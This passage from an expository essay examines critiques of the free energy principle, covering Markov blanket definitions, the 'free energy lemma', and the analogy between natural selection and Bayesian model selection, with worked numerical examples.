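In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) answers that Pearl and Friston blankets are one mathematical object in two settings, fixed networks and systems that change over time. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number among the whole numbers and the real numbers but has different properties in each. The analogy helps his critics just as much. There are infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 1 but no whole numbers, so a theorem about one setting needs a new proof in the other. Friston had applied the usual rule to the particles, tracing causes, effects and other causes of those effects, but he, Da Costa and Parr acknowledged in a 2020 paper that this rule does not apply directly to systems that change over time.

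Ramstead's other reply is that the free energy principle is physics, and that one can treat its models as useful fictions. On that view, he sees no robust difference between inference with a model and inference within one. The organism's model is only part of the scientist's model, in which a physical system behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations. He adds that scientists can score their models of an organism's boundary by model evidence and improve them.

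This position is consistent, but it reduces the second claim in the table to the first, because the only q it requires is the scientist's. It is also a retreat from a 2019 paper that Ramstead wrote with Friston and others, which called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological". Facchin (2022) argues in *There is no "inference within a model"* that the useful-fiction version of inference within a model isn't viable either.

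Friston's commentary, published with Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, is more realist. He says that the blankets model the real boundaries of actual systems, and that to exist is to become a map of one's territory. He accepts that no single blanket is privileged, since there are many ways to divide a system, but denies that this makes the divisions arbitrary. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. Bruineberg and colleagues are sympathetic, but point out that one can also treat a Friston blanket as a tool, or use a Pearl blanket to find something real.

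### From steady states to beliefs

A realist about the organism's q needs an argument that physical systems behave as if they had one. The argument starts with a bead on a spring in water, where water molecules knock it about at random. Over a long time, the bead's positions follow a bell curve, p\*(x). If the variance is 1, then −ln p\*(x) is x²/2 plus a constant, and the spring pulls the bead down the slope of this function. On average the bead moves towards more probable positions, so one can say that it minimises surprise. "Surprise" here only measures how rarely the bead visits a position and doesn't imply that the bead expects anything.

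A system with several parts may also circulate through equally probable states. Physicists call this solenoidal flow.

To get from surprise to beliefs, Friston divided a system into external, sensory, active and internal states, here e, s, a and i. Each internal state stands for a belief q(e | i) about what is outside, and the free energy is

F(s, a, i) = −ln p\*(s, a, i) + KL( q(e | i) ‖ p\*(e | s, a, i) )

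In his "free energy lemma", Friston claimed that the internal and active states move as if they were descending F, and that q then equals the exact posterior. If so, anything with a Markov blanket would appear to perform Bayesian inference.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that the argument fails at several steps. One problem is that papers on the principle had defined a blanket in two ways. In the first, internal and external states do not act on each other directly. In the second, they are statistically independent once the sensory and active states are known. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, four variables decay towards zero and influence one another, but the internal and external variables never interact directly. The correlation between those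 two variables when the sensory and active states are known, calculated from the numbers in the paper, is still 0.15.

The correlation between inside and outside comes from their history. In another commentary on the target paper, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl give the example of memorising a phone number from a piece of paper and then putting the paper in a box. The number is now in your head and in the box, but your senses no longer carry it. If the number is seven random digits, inside and outside share 16 nats of information. With a statistical blanket, they could share only what the senses and muscles carry at that moment.

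The lemma can also fail when both definitions are satisfied. Biehl and colleagues give systems for which no suitable q(e | i) exists. When one does exist, the match between the system's motion and F normally requires only that the KL term stay constant as the internal and active states change, not that it be small. Suppose the external state follows a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, whatever the other states do, and q is always a bell curve around 10 with the same variance. The bound gap is then always 50 nats. A creature with this q has beliefs that are always wrong by ten standard deviations, but the equations hold just as they would if its beliefs were right.

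We can rescue the lemma by letting q depend on the sensory and active states too, and defining it as the exact posterior. The lemma is then trivially true, but the observer has supplied q. Newer versions attach the belief to the average or most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues reply that the belief is then a function of the blanket, so it isn't clear that the internal states hold it. For example, each outdoor temperature has an average number of coats in a cloakroom and an average number of ice creams sold in the park. If no two temperatures give the same average number of coats, then by the same method the average coat count "encodes" a belief about ice cream.

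### How many systems qualify

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to an earlier version of this critique that some of the observations were correct but none undermined the principle. They restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket, and add conditions on solenoidal flow that guarantee both are satisfied. This excludes the counterexamples. They accept that early papers did not make the restriction explicit. They call the unlimited gap unremarkable in itself, and use it to distinguish exact from approximate inference.

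The mathematics holds under this restriction, but the principle's scope now depends on how many systems meet the conditions. Biehl and colleagues showed that in the strictest version, which Friston had assumed in 2013, the states form a chain in which sensory states can affect internal states only through active states. An animal with eyes is unlikely to be arranged this way. Friston and colleagues suggest that the strictest version suits a simple cell and that brains need the more general one.

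Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the principle's conditions on the simplest systems that could meet them, with linear equations and weak connections. The conditions held only in a very narrow range of parameters and required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. The researchers expect more complex systems to be less likely to meet the conditions, because strong or nonlinear connections create further dependencies.

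They also question how much we can learn from the principle about the systems that qualify. The principle describes the average direction of change over all occasions when the blanket is in a given state, which may be a poor guide to any one occasion. A playground swing passes its lowest point as often going left as going right, so its average velocity there is zero, yet it never stops there. In the linear systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied, the slope of free energy was similarly uninformative about what a particular agent would do next.

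Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, responded by deriving the exact conditions under which systems with a Gaussian steady state, including some nonlinear ones, have a blanket. They left the question of whether realistic systems meet these conditions to future work.

### Blankets over whole histories

Later formulations, such as the one in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, work with the probabilities of whole paths rather than of momentary states. This removes much of the difficulty about blankets. Let a prime mark the next moment. If inside and outside don't act on each other directly, and the random disturbances are independent, then

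p(e′, s′, a′, i′ | e, s, a, i) = p(e′ | e, s, a) p(s′ | e, s, a) × p(a′ | s, a, i) p(i′ | s, a, i)

The factors before the multiplication sign never contain the internal state, and those after it never contain the external state. The product over many moments separates in the same way. The internal and external histories are therefore independent given the full history of the sensory and active states, if they started out independent. The phone number is no longer a counterexample, because the history includes the moment when you read it. The result doesn't require a steady state or any conditions on solenoidal flow.

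But independence is only one step in the argument, which also requires showing that the internal states carry beliefs about the outside. A brain has access to its sensory history only through whatever trace that history has left. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl say only that a version of the principle built on histories would apply almost as broadly as intended, if someone can construct it.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that one can describe a steam engine and its Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that controls the steam supply, as performing active inference. If the free energy principle applies to governors as well as brains, showing that it applies to a brain doesn't establish that the brain compares models of its world.

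The philosopher Mel Andrews argued more generally in *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021) that the free energy principle is formal machinery, which doesn't describe anything in the world until someone specifies what its symbols stand for. This is close to Gershman's distinction between principles and theories. Andrews thinks the mistake is to read the mathematics as a description, and in a commentary defends free energy theorists against the charge that they generally do so. Either way, a proof about F can't show whether any animal selects models.

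### Evolution as model selection

Natural selection has a better formal claim to be Bayesian than anything in the steady-state argument. Let q(m) be the share of type m in a population and w(m) its fitness, the average number of offspring. After one generation, with no mutation,

q′(m) = q(m) w(m) / Σ q(m′) w(m′)

The replicator equation in biology has the same form as Bayes' rule, with fitness in place of likelihood and the population's mean fitness in place of model evidence.

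The coin example has an exact counterpart in plants. Suppose an annual plant makes some seeds that grow only in wet years and others that grow only in dry years. In family A, every plant makes half of each. Family B contains many lineages, each with its own fixed proportion θ of wet-year seeds, and these proportions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The families start equal in size, and eight of the next ten years are wet and two are dry. Over those years, each lineage in B grows in proportion to θ⁸(1 − θ)², so family B ends up 2.07 times as large as family A. The average proportion of wet-year seeds within B rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

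These are the numbers that Bayes' rule gave for the tosses. A single process has learned a parameter and compared two structures, so this is a clear physical case of what advocates of a single objective describe. But each plant follows the proportion it inherited and has learned nothing, and q exists only in the population.

The match also depends on the rule that seeds of the wrong kind die. If they instead do half as well as the right kind, then after the same ten years a lineage that makes only wet-year seeds has grown 1.6 times as much as one that makes 80%. Making only wet-year seeds is the best strategy available, even though "always wet" has zero evidence as a forecast after the first dry year. Treating relative fitness as the likelihood restores the parallel with Bayes' rule, and the wet-only strategy then corresponds to a forecast that gives a wet year a probability of two thirds.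 But that probability describes the payoffs, and nothing in the plant corresponds to it.

Natural selection also differs from Bayesian model selection in more familiar ways. The fitness of a type can depend on how common it is, while the probability a model gives to data doesn't depend on how many people believe the model. In small populations, good types can die out by chance. Mutation also keeps adding types that weren't specified in advance, which explains where new structures come from in evolution, but the Bayesian analogy doesn't include this process.

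Friston, Thornton and Clark went further in 2012 and called fitness and negative free energy "the same thing". Walter Veit and Heather Browning, also commenting on Bruineberg and colleagues, reply that nobody has explained why an organism that minimises free energy should leave more offspring. The example of the animal that starves with little surprise supports them. Natural selection can keep the animal's expectation of food fixed only because selection uses a different standard from the animal's own surprise. A defender could repeat the reply to the dark-room objection, that surprise is relative to a model, and add that evolution built the model. That may be right, but then the model was selected by reproductive success, and the animal's free energy is low only relative to a model it did not select.

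Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, sets out the parallel without starting from free energy. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

where w is fitness divided by its mean. The covariance is the change due to some types becoming more common. The other part is the change within the types themselves. Suppose half the plants make 50% wet-year seeds and half make 80%, and seeds of the wrong kind die. One wet year raises the average from 0.65 to 0.685 through the covariance. If every lineage also shifted its own proportion up by 0.02, the average would reach 0.705.

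Frank shows that natural selection, Bayesian updating and the main training methods for neural networks all fit an expanded version of this equation, and he also relates Friston's models to it. He says explicitly that the result is a way of writing down change, not an empirical hypothesis. His version makes it easier than free energy does to see whose model is being selected, because it unifies selection and learning but keeps them in separate terms that show how much of a change each produced.

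### Looking for a comparison inside the organism

Scientists could still look for evidence that an organism compares structures, but they would have to rule out simpler processes that produce the same behaviour. Suppose a bag starts with one ticket marked "heads" and one marked "tails". After each toss, someone adds a ticket for the result, and the bag's "guess" is a ticket drawn at random. After eight heads and two tails, nine of the twelve tickets are marked heads, so the guess is heads with probability 0.75. These probabilities match model B's forecasts after every possible sequence. A scientist who described the bag as a Bayesian using model B would predict the probability of each guess exactly, and model evidence would support the description, even though nothing in the bag compares model B with another model.

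An observer who does compare models A and B, and averages over them, expects heads with probability 0.67 after the same tosses. A bag that starts with four tickets of each kind also gives 0.67. The scientist needs other sequences to tell the two apart. After ten heads in a row, the observer's probability of heads is 0.91 and the bag's is 0.78. About 50 guesses made after such runs would give strong evidence for one or the other.

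Even a clear result in the observer's favour would not show whether a person compares two models or learns the bias within a single one. Averaging over models A and B gives the same forecasts as a single model of the coin whose prior puts half its probability on a bias of exactly 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly, so no sequence of guesses can distinguish the two methods. This mathematical equivalence is the attraction of the single objective. Experimenters could find out whether a brain uses one process or two only by looking inside it, for example by finding a signal that tracks whether the coin is fair and testing whether they can disturb it without disturbing what the person has learned about the bias.
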